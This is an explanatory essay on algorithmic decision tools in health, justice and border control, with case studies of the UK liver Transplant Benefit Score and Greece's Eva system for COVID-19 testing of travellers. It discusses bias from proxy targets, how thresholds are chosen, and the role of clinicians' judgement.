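# Algorithmic decisions in health, public safety and employment, and what becomes of human judgement

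## How records of many people become a decision about one

Algorithmic decision-making means using a formula or a computer program to decide about a person, or to advise the official, clinician or manager who decides. Hospitals use it to rank patients for scarce treatment, insurers to estimate how long someone will need care, police forces to assess how much danger a threatened person is in, courts to weigh release before trial, and job centres and employers to sort applicants. The algorithm usually produces a score, which is a number or category assigned to a person or case, most often a predicted probability.

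This practice predates computers. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to find out which facts about prisoners were associated with new crimes after release (Recht, 2025, *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*). Burgess chose 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, scored each 0 or 1, and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

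People have argued about such calculations ever since. Some fear that they will displace the judgement of the person handling the case, and others reply that this judgement was often worse than the calculation. Both could be right about different systems, and much depends on how the records are turned into a decision.

### From the records to a score

An organisation first pools records of past cases, such as those of patients, defendants or claimants. These training data include the facts known about each person at the time and what happened afterwards. The names are usually removed. Somebody chooses the target, which is the recorded outcome the algorithm will predict, such as rearrest or days in a nursing home. A statistical procedure then finds the weights that bring the predictions closest to the recorded outcomes. Each weight determines how much a fact raises or lowers the prediction.

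The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that many American courts consult before trial, adds up whole-number points for nine risk factors, and the total can be worked out by hand. According to Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, its developers derived the points from a dataset of 750,000 observations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, found that most criminal risk tools now in use are of this older statistical kind. They could identify only one that used more advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board.

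A member of staff or a database supplies the same kinds of facts about each new person, and the weights turn those facts into a score. The last step is to compare the score with a threshold, above which the case is treated differently. For example, a patient gets a nurse or a defendant stays in jail.

### What removing the names does

Anonymised data are records that nobody can any longer trace to a person. If a code has replaced the name and a key still links the two, the data are only pseudonymised. The distinction matters in European law because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to information that is not personal data, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*. A developer therefore does not have to follow the regulation when handling a pool of truly anonymous records.

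The same pool of records can be anonymous when one organisation holds it and not when another does, according to *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted for consultation in July 2026. The guidelines treat data as anonymous if they do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. The idea that this can depend on the holder comes from a court case about a failed Spanish bank, summarised in PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data*. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had sent shareholders' comments to the firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that such data might not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of finding out who the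 people were. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that in October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the present definition of personal data in a pending reform and to add standards for pseudonymisation, with negotiations to follow.

These privacy measures protect the people whose records went into the pool, but they do little for the person whom the organisation scores later. That person may never have been in the pool, and the organisation has to identify them to use their score. Deleting names also leaves the patterns in the data. If past claimants with a certain work history fared badly, the model's weights reflect that, and a new claimant with the same history gets a low score however carefully the developer protected the earlier claimants' privacy.

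Eric Loomis, an American defendant, objected after a judge consulted a commercial risk tool called COMPAS at his sentencing. According to Solove and Matsumi's *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), he argued that the score denied him due process because it was based on the reoffending statistics of other people and not on data about him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2016 and held that the tool merely gave the judge "more complete information".

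### Choosing what to predict

The target deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Organisations often have no record of the thing they care about, so developers predict a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) shows how badly this can go. The researchers obtained the inputs, outputs and target of a commercial product that American health systems were using to choose patients for extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The health systems meant this care for people with the greatest needs, but the algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year.

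The algorithm predicted cost well, and about equally well for Black and White patients. It did not use race as an input. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the programme automatically selected people, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

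To measure the effect on selection, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. People usually quote the 46.5% figure, but the simulation relied on knowing how ill everyone actually was. When the team trained new algorithms, which had to make predictions, the change was smaller though still large. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the algorithm predicted total cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted active chronic conditions.

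The manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own data for about 3.7 million patients. Changing the algorithm's target to a combination of health and cost, with the same inputs and training process, then cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. An auditor who had checked only whether the algorithm predicted its target accurately would have passed the original version.

### From the score to an action

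Suppose an agency assesses 1,000 people, and 50 of them will have the outcome it wants to prevent. The base rate, which is how common the outcome is in the whole group, is 5%. Suppose too that the threshold flags 70% of those 50 people and 20% of the other 950.

| | Will have the outcome | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 190 | 225 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 760 | 775 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

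Of the 225 flags, 35 (16%) are right. The agency misses 15 cases among the 775 people it does not flag. The tool flags most of the true cases, but most of its flags are wrong because the people who will not have the outcome outnumber those who will by nineteen to one. If the base rate were 30% and everything else stayed the same, 60% of the flags would be right.

The flag is still informative, because a flagged person is about three times as likely as the average person in the group to have the outcome, and an unflagged person is less than half as likely. Whether a 16% chance of the outcome justifies acting depends on the action. Phoning 190 people who did not need a call is a small waste, but needlessly jailing 190 people for a night is a much greater harm.

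"Accuracy", the share of all predictions that are correct, hides this. The tool in the example is 79.5% accurate, but an agency that flagged nobody would score 95%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn against the measure for this reason. Researchers often prefer the area under the curve (AUC), which shows how well a score separates true cases from the rest across all possible thresholds. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A review they cite found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six American pretrial tools. The invented tool would have an AUC of 0.75 from its single flag, so the example is not unfair to real tools.

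The threshold for acting on a prediction depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. If a person has probability q of having the outcome, the expected harm of doing nothing is q times the harm of a miss, and the expected harm of acting is (1 − q) times the harm of a false alarm. Acting is better when doing nothing has the larger expected harm. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%; if the two are equally bad, it is 50%. Data cannot determine that ratio. Someone has to decide how many people it is acceptable to trouble unnecessarily to catch one more case, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the threshold as a normative choice. In practice, it may be set in a technical manual, where few people would think to look for a decision about values.

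### What the records leave out

A record holds what somebody thought to enter, in a form a computer can process. It may show that a man missed a court date but omit that his child was in hospital. Solove and Matsumi argue that databases capture what people do but seldom why. Other facts are missing because no form has a box for them, or because the clerk was busy. The outcome may not be settled yet either, since whether someone reoffends depends partly on the sentence, what happens in prison and who will give them work afterwards.

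Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the recorded facts as X and the machine's prediction as f(X), because it depends on those facts alone. A human judge has X too, and also unrecorded facts U, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. But the judge can also be swayed by noise, ε, such as fatigue, a defendant's manner or some other striking detail that is of little use in predicting the future. The human prediction is therefore g(X, U, ε).

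U is the decision-maker's private information, and it is the main reason to expect that a human being might improve on a score. But U comes mixed with noise, ε, and the two are hard to tell apart. A judge who senses remorse may have noticed something real or may be responding to a good suit. People may also weigh the same X differently from one case to the next, which a fixed formula does not do. Unrecorded facts therefore give a person an advantage over the score only if they improve decisions more than the accompanying noise worsens them.

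### Meehl and the broken leg

Psychologists were arguing about whether group statistics apply to individuals long before courts had risk tools. In 1942 Gordon Allport objected that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so. Allport thought the outcome depended on that person's own life, not on population frequencies. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill later replied, about medicine, that if every patient were truly unique, doctors would have no basis for choosing treatments either, since they too rely on what they have seen happen before.

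Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, made the quarrel testable. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he asked whether a rule based on past frequencies or an expert's informal judgement predicts better when the possible outcomes are few and both use the same data. He concluded that the rule was seldom worse and often better. The parole study was his earliest example. Recht reports that Burgess compared the points system with two prison psychiatrists on about 1,000 men. Predictions that a man would behave were right about 85% and 80% of the time for the two psychiatrists, and 86% for the points system. Predictions that a man would violate parole were right 30% and 51% of the time for the psychiatrists, and 51% for the points system. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the points system gave a prediction for everyone.

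Later reviews also favoured mechanical and statistical methods over clinicians. Grove and colleagues, in 2000, compared 136 predictions and found the mechanical method clearly better in 46%, about level in 48% and clearly worse in fewer than 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues, in 2006, found that 52% of 48 predictions favoured the statistical method and 10% favoured the clinicians. Because ties were common in both reviews, the claim that these methods are rarely worse than clinicians has firmer support than the claim that they are much better.

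Meehl also supplied the best-known argument for the other side. In his example, an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will lower the prediction to nearly zero. The table still gives 90% because it doesn't record the broken leg, which is U in the notation above.

Meehl did not think this vindicated the clinician. Experts who claim to spot exceptions can be checked by counting how often they are right when they say that a case is different. If predictions are judged by their squared error, then on a Friday when Glotz really has a broken leg, the table's prediction of 0.9 has an error of 0.81 and the clinician's prediction of zero has none. On a Friday when the clinician only imagines a broken leg, Glotz will probably go to the cinema, and the clinician's squared error will be about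 0.8 higher than the table's on average. These differences are about equal, so a clinician who overrides the table with a prediction of zero has to be right at least half the time to do as well as the table.

Recht thinks the contest favoured statistics from the start because predictions were judged by their average score. If that score is squared error, the best possible prediction for everyone in a group with identical recorded facts is the share of the group who had the outcome, which is a statistic. Recht adds that real tools fall short of this ideal because populations change, and medical risk scores can stay in use for decades after they have stopped predicting well.

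The proof is sound, but it covers only predictions made from X. Someone who reliably knows U can divide the groups more finely and do better, even when judged by the average result. Recht's other objection is harder to answer with data. A doctor or a judge may care about benefits that the agreed measure leaves out, and the person the decision affects cares about one case and has no stake in the average. But an agency that decides thousands of cases owes something to everyone in them, and an official's exceptions can harm people as well as spare them.

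### Who decides once there is a score

Much depends on how the organisation uses its score. Albright describes four settings, ordered from least to most reliant on the algorithm. In the first, people decide without an algorithm. In the second, they receive only a prediction, such as a 30% risk of a missed court date. In the third, they also receive a recommendation, such as "release". In the fourth, a rule based on the algorithm determines the outcome.

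Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires a threshold, and choosing that threshold involves a judgement about which errors matter. Two agencies with the same predictions could therefore make opposite recommendations. Albright found that recommendations in Kentucky changed judges' bail decisions even where the judges already had the predictions.

A score can be one basis for a decision or its deciding factor. It is a basis when someone weighs it with other information and could reach a different conclusion from the one it suggests. It is the deciding factor when the outcome follows from it and a different score would have changed that outcome. European data protection law makes a roughly similar distinction, with its own tests. The American care programme used scores in both ways. It selected patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment on their score alone. It referred those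 from the 55th to the 97th percentile to their own doctors, with further information from their medical records, and the doctors considered whether the programme would help.

Those doctors knew their patients, had the authority to depart from the ranking and very likely had some of the facts they needed to do so. Overall, though, their choices barely changed the racial make-up the ranking produced, so most of the damage done by the cost target remained. Of the patients who ended up in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that a random draw among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in their own test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have given 26.9%.

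One possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without weighing other evidence. Solove and Matsumi add a workplace reason: an official who departs from the score may have to justify doing so at length, while one who follows it has nothing to explain. For either reason, a system that officially belongs to Albright's second or third setting can move towards the fourth without anyone changing a rule. Counting overrides, the decisions that depart from a recommendation, will show how far this has gone, but only the outcomes of those cases can show whether the overrides responded to real broken legs or imagined ones.

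## Who gets a donated liver: the United Kingdom's Transplant Benefit Score

The United Kingdom's seven liver transplant centres never have enough donated livers. On 1 April 2023 the waiting list held 815 people, and another 1,148 joined over the following year. During that year, 884 of these patients received a transplant (Mehew, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). A liver given to one patient is unavailable to the others, some of whom die or become too ill for surgery before another comes. Since 2018 a number called the Transplant Benefit Score has set the order in which most adults are offered livers.

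The score covers only livers from donors after brain death (DBD). NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, still distributes livers from donors after circulatory death (DCD), whose hearts have stopped, much as it did before 2018. Its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) puts the risk that a DCD liver transplant will fail at about twice that of a DBD transplant.

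### Allocation by zone

Under the older rules, a DBD liver went first to anyone in the country who would die very soon without one, and then to a few other small groups. If none of them took it, the offer went to the transplant centre whose zone included the donor's hospital, and that centre chose one of its own patients. If it declined, the offer went to the other centres in rotation, and the centre that accepted chose from its own patients.

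Clinicians chose recipients by estimated need. They consulted UKELD, the United Kingdom's score for end-stage liver disease, which predicts survival on the waiting list, but made the decision themselves. Each centre compared only its own patients, so it could give a liver to someone who might safely have waited while a sicker person died in another zone.

In November 2013 the national liver advisory group's working unit began looking for the allocation system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. The three main options were to rank patients by need, with those who would die soonest first; by utility, favouring those who would live longest with the new liver; or by benefit, the difference between predicted survival with and without a transplant. The review article *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that,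 in simulations, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and gave the most years of life across the whole list. Most countries have relied on urgency because survival after a transplant is hard to predict, as *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* points out, so it was somewhat risky for the British scheme to use that prediction.

### Two predictions and a subtraction

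The National Liver Offering Scheme, which began on 20 March 2018, calculates for each compatible patient:

benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival on the waiting list

Both terms count only time alive within the next five years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) confirms the five-year limit and calls the two models M2 (after transplant) and M1 (on the waiting list). Because M2 includes facts about the donor, a patient's score changes with each liver that becomes available. The computer first excludes patients whose blood group or weight doesn't fit, then ranks the rest from highest benefit to lowest.

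The calculation uses seven donor factors and 21 recipient factors. The recipient factors include age, sex, the cause of the liver disease, several blood tests, whether the patient needs kidney support and, in the original version, whether they were in hospital. For a patient with liver cancer, the models also use the number and size of the tumours and a blood marker called AFP. Statisticians estimated the original weights from data on 4,827 people who joined the list between 2006 and 2012 and 3,484 transplants from the same years.

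M1 was the harder model to build. Nobody can observe how long a transplanted patient would have lived without the transplant. In those years livers generally went to people in need, so patients tended to get a transplant, and so leave the records, when their risk of dying was high. A model that treated these departures as random would underestimate the risk of waiting.

The statisticians corrected for this by giving more weight to similar patients who had stayed on the list. If half of a certain kind of patient received transplants, each of the others counted roughly twice. But the statisticians judged similarity only by the recorded factors. If a surgeon had moved a patient forward because of something unrecorded, that decision affected the training data and the correction did not account for it.

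The records also included few people who were still waiting after two years, so the later part of the five-year forecast was based on little data.

### What the five-year limit does

The table compares two invented patients competing for the same liver. The first three columns of figures show years of life within the five-year limit. The last column is a guess at the gain over a whole lifetime, which the score does not use.

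| Invented patient | Without transplant | With transplant | Benefit in the score | Lifetime gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 25 |
| Aged 60 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13 |

The 60-year-old ranks first by a wide margin, although the 30-year-old stands to gain almost twice as many years. No improvement in the younger patient's prospects after surgery could change the order. If M1 predicts that a patient will live 4.2 of the next five years without a transplant, the transplant can add at most 0.8 years within that period, however long the new liver lasts.

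There is a decent argument for putting the 60-year-old first. The 60-year-old will probably die soon without the liver, while the 30-year-old will probably live to receive another offer, so this order might save both. Forecasts over 20 or 30 years would also be much less reliable, and a lifetime horizon would push older people down the list simply because they have fewer years left.

The argument weakens if the younger patient's wait goes on for years. Seven patient organisations raised this point in a joint response to the official review of the scheme (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. The organisations wrote that the designers had chosen five years because they lacked longer-term data, and that the limit underestimates the benefit for younger people.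 They asked for more weight on years gained after the fifth. How much a sixth or a twentieth year should count is a question of values, although in 2018 the lack of longer-term data largely settled it.

### Older and younger patients

The effect also appears in real patients. Among 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom the Edinburgh transplant unit assessed between 2002 and 2023, those aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49 had equally severe disease, with a median UKELD of 56 in both groups. Yet the median predicted benefit was 1,317 days for the older group and 706 days for the younger.

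Almost all of that gap came from M1, which predicted a median survival without a transplant of 263 days for the older patients and 861 days for the younger ones. M2 predicted nearly the same survival after a transplant for both groups, 1,599 days for the older patients and 1,573 for the younger ones. Both figures are close to the cap of about 1,826 days, which left almost no room for the younger patients' predicted survival to be longer.

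Some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. These figures come from modelling at one unit, with some synthetic data, so they show how the formula behaves but can't show how many people it harmed. Older people may well die sooner than younger people with the same blood results, but given the limited records, it is doubtful whether the difference is as large as M1 makes it.

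After the scheme began, livers shifted from younger to older patients, and death rates on the waiting list evened out across age groups. A defender would call that a success, since older patients had been dying more often. Younger patients waited longer as a result. *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*, published by agediscrimination.info, reports that by 2023 they were waiting an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. It also reports NHS Blood and Transplant's defence that it makes hard choices to save as many lives as possible.

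The number of days a patient lives is also a narrow measure of what a transplant does. One patient in the joint response waited more than three years, lost the ability to work and spent the days napping on a sofa. "I wasn't living; I was existing," the patient said. The score counts each of those days as a full day of survival without a transplant, which lowered the patient's priority.

### When cancer appeared to lengthen life

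Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, found a stranger fault in the score, which gave simulated patients with chronic liver disease a lower chance of an offer when liver cancer was added. M1 predicted that a patient with a small tumour would survive roughly twice as long without a transplant as the same patient without cancer, and several tumours had about the same effect on the prediction.

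Tumours probably look protective in people with failing livers because of who was in the training data. People with liver cancer often join the list because of the tumour, while their liver still works fairly well. In the original data their median bilirubin, which rises in the blood as the liver fails, was 21, compared with 57 for other patients. Only 4% of them were in hospital, compared with 17% of the others. The statisticians fitted a separate M1 for cancer patients, using data from just 660 people. A patient with both a tumour and a badly failing liver therefore got a prediction from a model based on few similar cases.

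The fault seems to have affected real patients. In the scheme's first three years, cancer patients rarely received a liver through the score, and they were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated. That comparison can't show how many would have lived under the older rules. Still, a model that treats a dangerous disease as a favourable sign would have needed correcting even if the waiting-list figures had shown no problem.

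NHS Blood and Transplant already knew that cancer patients were getting few offers. Its advisory group had set up a working unit in November 2019 to re-estimate the models, and one of the main results it tracked in simulations was how often a cancer patient came first. The new estimates took effect in October 2022, five months before the letter from Attia and colleagues. Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues (2023) continued the argument in *The Lancet* in July 2023 with a reply, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. The patient organisations cite both publications when mentioning an adjustment meant to help cancer patients, and in April 2025 they were still asking whether it had worked.

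### Did fewer people die waiting?

In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, the scheme's designers, Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), compared national registry data from before and after it began in March 2018. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and survival from the day of joining the list improved. Survival after transplant did not get worse. This had been a worry, because a system that favours very ill patients might have given livers to people who would die even with a transplant.

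This is good evidence that the scheme did no overall harm, but weaker evidence that the score caused the improvement, since the comparison also reflects everything else that changed between the two periods. Later results were also less consistent. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the waiting list was 10% to 11% before the scheme, and varied between 6% and 12% across periods afterwards. Within two years of joining, the share was 12% to 14% before the scheme and 9% to 14% afterwards.

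Patients did much better than before in some periods and slightly worse in at least one. The pandemic makes these results harder to interpret, because the scheme stopped making offers to named patients for over three months in 2020 and four centres closed temporarily the following winter. One-year survival after transplant has not changed significantly for either kind of liver.

### Where clinicians still decide

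Clinicians decide who joins the waiting list, and only patients on the list get a score. A centre assesses the patient against national criteria, such as the minimum UKELD. If the patient doesn't meet them, the centre can appeal to the National Appeals Panel, which has existed since 2011. Each of the seven centres has one vote, except that the appealing centre may not vote, and an appeal succeeds with four votes in favour.

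The panel received 149 appeals between 2011 and 2020 and approved 128. Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 had a transplant. Among those 95, 98% were alive after one year and 90% after five, slightly better than the national figures for standard patients. These results suggest that doctors can make exceptions to a rule without wasting livers. They don't prove that the panel is especially good at choosing candidates, because the patients were fairly young, with a median age of 39, and the figures leave out approved patients who deteriorated before a liver became available.

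The panel decides only whether a patient joins the list. Approval brings no automatic priority, and patients admitted as ordinary cases wait under the ordinary rules. The panel can admit someone because their quality of life is very poor and a transplant should improve it, but if that person then enters the scored part of the list, their score does not take quality of life into account.

Several groups bypass the score. Patients with acute liver failure who meet the super-urgent criteria come first, in order of waiting time. Patients with variant syndromes, such as unbearable itching, have a separate queue, also ordered by waiting time. The system randomly assigns about one in ten of the remaining adult livers to that queue.

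For everyone else, the computer selects a patient and the surgeon has 45 minutes to accept or decline the liver, weighing its risks against those of waiting for another. The surgeon may refuse it for that patient but may not give it to a different patient instead. The choice of who gets the offer is an example of the fourth of Albright's settings, in which a rule decides.

Surgeons often use that veto. By September 2025, 69 patients had each been named for 11 or more livers, and one had been named for 34. Of the roughly 4,400 livers that reached the scored stage, about 2,400 went to a patient the score had named. When every named offer fails, the liver is offered on a "fast track", where centres may again choose whom to treat, and 777 livers went to patients this way.

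Something other than the new ranking probably explains why livers were more likely to go unused after the scheme began. After allowing for differences between donors, Mehew and colleagues found that the odds of a DBD liver going unused had risen by 24%. But the odds also rose by 27% for DCD livers, whose allocation had not changed.

Centres also still choose the recipients of DCD livers, which supplied 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first ninety months. Clinicians chose the patient in more than a third of all transplants when fast-track livers are included.

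### What the surgeon knew, and what the surgeon could not see

A surgeon choosing among a centre's own patients may know who has had infections twice a week, who is declining faster than the blood tests suggest and who could cope with a riskier liver. In *NLOS*, its response to the draft of the official review, the charity PSC Support calls centre-based DCD allocation "a lifeline" for some of its patients, because clinicians have used it to help people whom the score leaves waiting. The charity is an interested party and gives no figures, but it describes clinicians using their knowledge of patients as one would hope.

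Nobody has measured how many years of life surgeons added by using knowledge that was not recorded, and the simulations behind the scheme probably could not have. The simulations for the 2022 update calculated each system's life-years by adding up patients' expected survival. If expected survival depends only on recorded facts, this total leaves out any benefit from a surgeon choosing well for an unrecorded reason. The designers showed that benefit ranking does better than zonal choice on the facts the registry records.

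But however well surgeons knew their own patients, they could not compare them with patients on the six other lists, and a patient's chances depended partly on where donors happened to die. Knowing a patient better does not correct this and may make it worse, since doctors naturally fight for the people they know.

The older system was also harder to inspect. Attia and colleagues could run simulated patients through the formula, change one fact at a time and expose the cancer fault. No one can test the judgement of seven transplant teams over many years in that way, and if a centre had undervalued cancer patients, outsiders might never have found out. But the patient organisations complain that the formula's weights are unclear, and a patient with a low priority has no one to appeal to. A mistake in a national formula can also affect patients across the country. In September 2019 an untested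 software change altered which patients appeared as named recipients, and the change took eight days to remove.

On balance, the national list seems worth having. The objections to it are about the Transplant Benefit Score and the lack of any exception to that score.

### Revision and review

The 2022 update corrected some odd choices in the original M1, which had treated everyone who joined after 2012 as if they had joined in the first year of its data: 2006, or 2009 for patients with cancer. The working unit wanted new patients to count with the most recent group instead. It also dropped factors that were not statistically significant and replaced the poorly supported later part of the survival curve with an estimate that drew on other registries. Clinicians can't change an individual patient's rank, but as a committee they can change the rule for all patients. In May 2023, after discussion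 among the clinicians who monitor the scheme, NHS Blood and Transplant set the effect of being in hospital to zero for patients without cancer, even though that factor was statistically significant in the data.

A broader review followed in 2025. According to PSC Support, the review's draft recommended a score that starts from need and includes quality of life, and advised against using age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed extra points for certain diagnoses, a public calculator and a way to appeal a patient's priority. The charity welcomed these proposals but noted that changes agreed earlier had not been made after more than five years. It asked that centres keep choosing who receives livers donated after circulatory death (DCD) until a new system had been shown to work.

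The review committee had finished by December 2025, and Manas (2025) named Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford to lead the next phase in *Medical Director Bulletin*. Rowe also signed the 2023 letter about cancer patients. In July 2026, Mehew and colleagues still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use.

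## Whom to test for COVID-19 at the Greek border: the Eva system

Greece had too few coronavirus tests in the summer of 2020, just as Britain has too few donated livers, but its shortage was easier to manage. New tests became available every morning, and within about two days each one showed whether the traveller was infected. From August to the end of October, a system called Eva chose which arriving travellers to test. It used reinforcement learning, meaning that it used the results of its earlier choices to make later ones.

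### More arrivals than tests

The European Union wanted its members to allow non-essential travel again from July 2020. Kimon Drakopoulos, a Greek data scientist at the University of Southern California, e-mailed the prime minister to offer help and got a reply within hours, according to a *Nature* article excerpted by the news site Protothema (2021). Hamsa Bastani, who designed Eva with him and others, told Scheimer in *Smarter health* (2022) that 30,000 to 100,000 travellers arrived each day and that Greece could test about 7,500 of them. New laboratory machines would have taken three to six months to arrive, and Greek experts did not yet trust rapid tests.

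Greece first planned to pick travellers at random. Most European governments instead set entry rules by country. People from a "white" country could enter freely, those from a "grey" one needed a negative test before travelling, those from a "red" one had to quarantine, and those from a "black" one could enter only for an essential reason. Governments based these lists mainly on published cases, deaths and test results, but their lists still differed. On 1 July 2020, some countries on Spain's white list were on Croatia's grey or red lists.

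Countries' published COVID-19 figures were poor. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues report in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* that 51% of the daily testing figures for the relevant countries were missing in the months before Eva began. Spain once reported a large negative number of deaths to correct an earlier total. Even good figures were a poor guide to infection among travellers, because countries mostly tested sick people, while the travellers were younger than the general population and felt well enough to go on holiday.

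The team tried to predict from published figures which countries' travellers had an infection rate above 0.5%. The AUC was between 0.50 and 0.52, about as good as guessing, and reached 0.62 only when the model could treat each country differently. The team checked these predictions against Eva's own noisy estimates, so the results may slightly understate how useful the published figures were.

### From a form to an estimate

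Each household completed a form at least 24 hours before arrival. Eva used four facts from it: country, region, age group and sex. Combining them all would have produced over 500,000 types of traveller, most with no test results, so the designers started with country alone. Once a week, Eva used LASSO, a statistical method that keeps only the factors that clearly improve a prediction, to find groups that tested positive more often than the rest of their country. If travellers from Madrid did, for example, the type "Spain" was split into "Madrid" and "Spain except Madrid".

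Only a few regions became separate types. Age and sex never mattered, probably because one person filled in the form for the whole household and gave their own.

Eva then estimated each type's infection rate daily from the latest 14 days of results. Only about two in every 1,000 tests were positive, so the raw percentages were nearly useless for countries with few travellers. These percentages were typically off by at least 1.8 percentage points, about nine times the usual infection rate, so guessing zero for every country would have been more accurate.

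The remedy, which Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, explain in detail, was to pull each type's estimate towards the average:

estimate = (S × average rate + n × rate found in this type) ÷ (S + n)

Here n is the number of tests on that type, and S is the weight given to the average, expressed as a number of tests. Eva calculated S from the data.

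Suppose the average rate is 0.2% and S is 200. Country A has 3 positives in 100 tests, a raw rate of 3%, and its estimate is (0.4 + 3) ÷ 300, or about 1.1%. Country B has no positives in 5 tests. Its estimate is 0.4 ÷ 205, just under 0.2%, because five negative results are too few to lower it much.

### Why country B still gets tests

To catch the most infections today, Greece should use its tests on travellers from country A. Computer scientists call this exploiting what is already known. But country B's rate is very uncertain. On the same assumptions, there is about a one in twenty chance that it is above 0.8%, four times the estimate. If Greece never tests B's travellers, it will not learn whether the rate is that high, and it could miss a new outbreak there for weeks. Computer scientists call testing them to learn the rate exploring.

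Eva ranked the types by an index that combined the estimated rate with an allowance for uncertainty. It assigned a test to the type with the highest index, recalculated that type's index and repeated this until the tests or the travellers ran out. Each test assigned to country B lowered its index by reducing the uncertainty about it, so B got some tests but many fewer than A.

The designers adjusted the system so that every type of traveller with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests a fortnight. They considered this roughly enough to tell an infection rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1%, which seems optimistic. At a rate of 0.5%, 500 tests would find 2.5 infections on average, but more than a quarter of the time they would find one or none.

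After an early spike, the share of exploratory tests was about 40%. These went to travellers whom the system would have ignored if it had tested only the types of traveller with the highest estimated infection rates. Some officials thought these tests wasteful until the designers showed them charts of how uncertain the estimates were. Because most of the exploratory tests went to types of medium risk, the average estimated infection rate among the people tested was only about 20% lower than it would have been without exploring.

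Test results took 24 to 48 hours, and Eva had to select all of a day's travellers for testing at the start of the day. An ordinary algorithm of this kind would have kept assigning tests to travellers from a country with an uncertain infection rate while the first results were still pending. Eva avoided this by treating each pending test as if it had already returned the expected result. In the designers' check on data for 1 September 2020, the program without this adjustment would have tested over half the travellers from a country with 0.54 infections per 1,000 and only about 30% of those from a country with 2.89. With the adjustment, it tested nearly everyone from the riskier country and very few from the safer one.

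### How many more infections it found

In August and September, Greece tested about 17% of arriving households. The table shows how many infected travellers without symptoms Eva found for each one that another method would have found with the same number of tests.

| Alternative method | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| Testing by published cases | 1.45 | 1.09 |
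| Testing by published deaths | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Testing by published share of positive tests | 1.25 | 1.14 |

At the height of the travel season, Eva found up to two to four times as many as random testing would have.

These comparisons are modelled, because Greece never ran the alternatives. Suppose Eva tested 80% of one country's travellers and found eight infections. Because Eva chose people at random within each type, a method that tested 20% of those travellers would probably have found two. Bastani and colleagues added up such estimates across all countries and days. The approach is sound, and they gave the methods based on published figures an advantage by using data that others had since cleaned. The margin of error is still sizeable. Random testing would have found 54% of Eva's total, give or take about nine percentage points.

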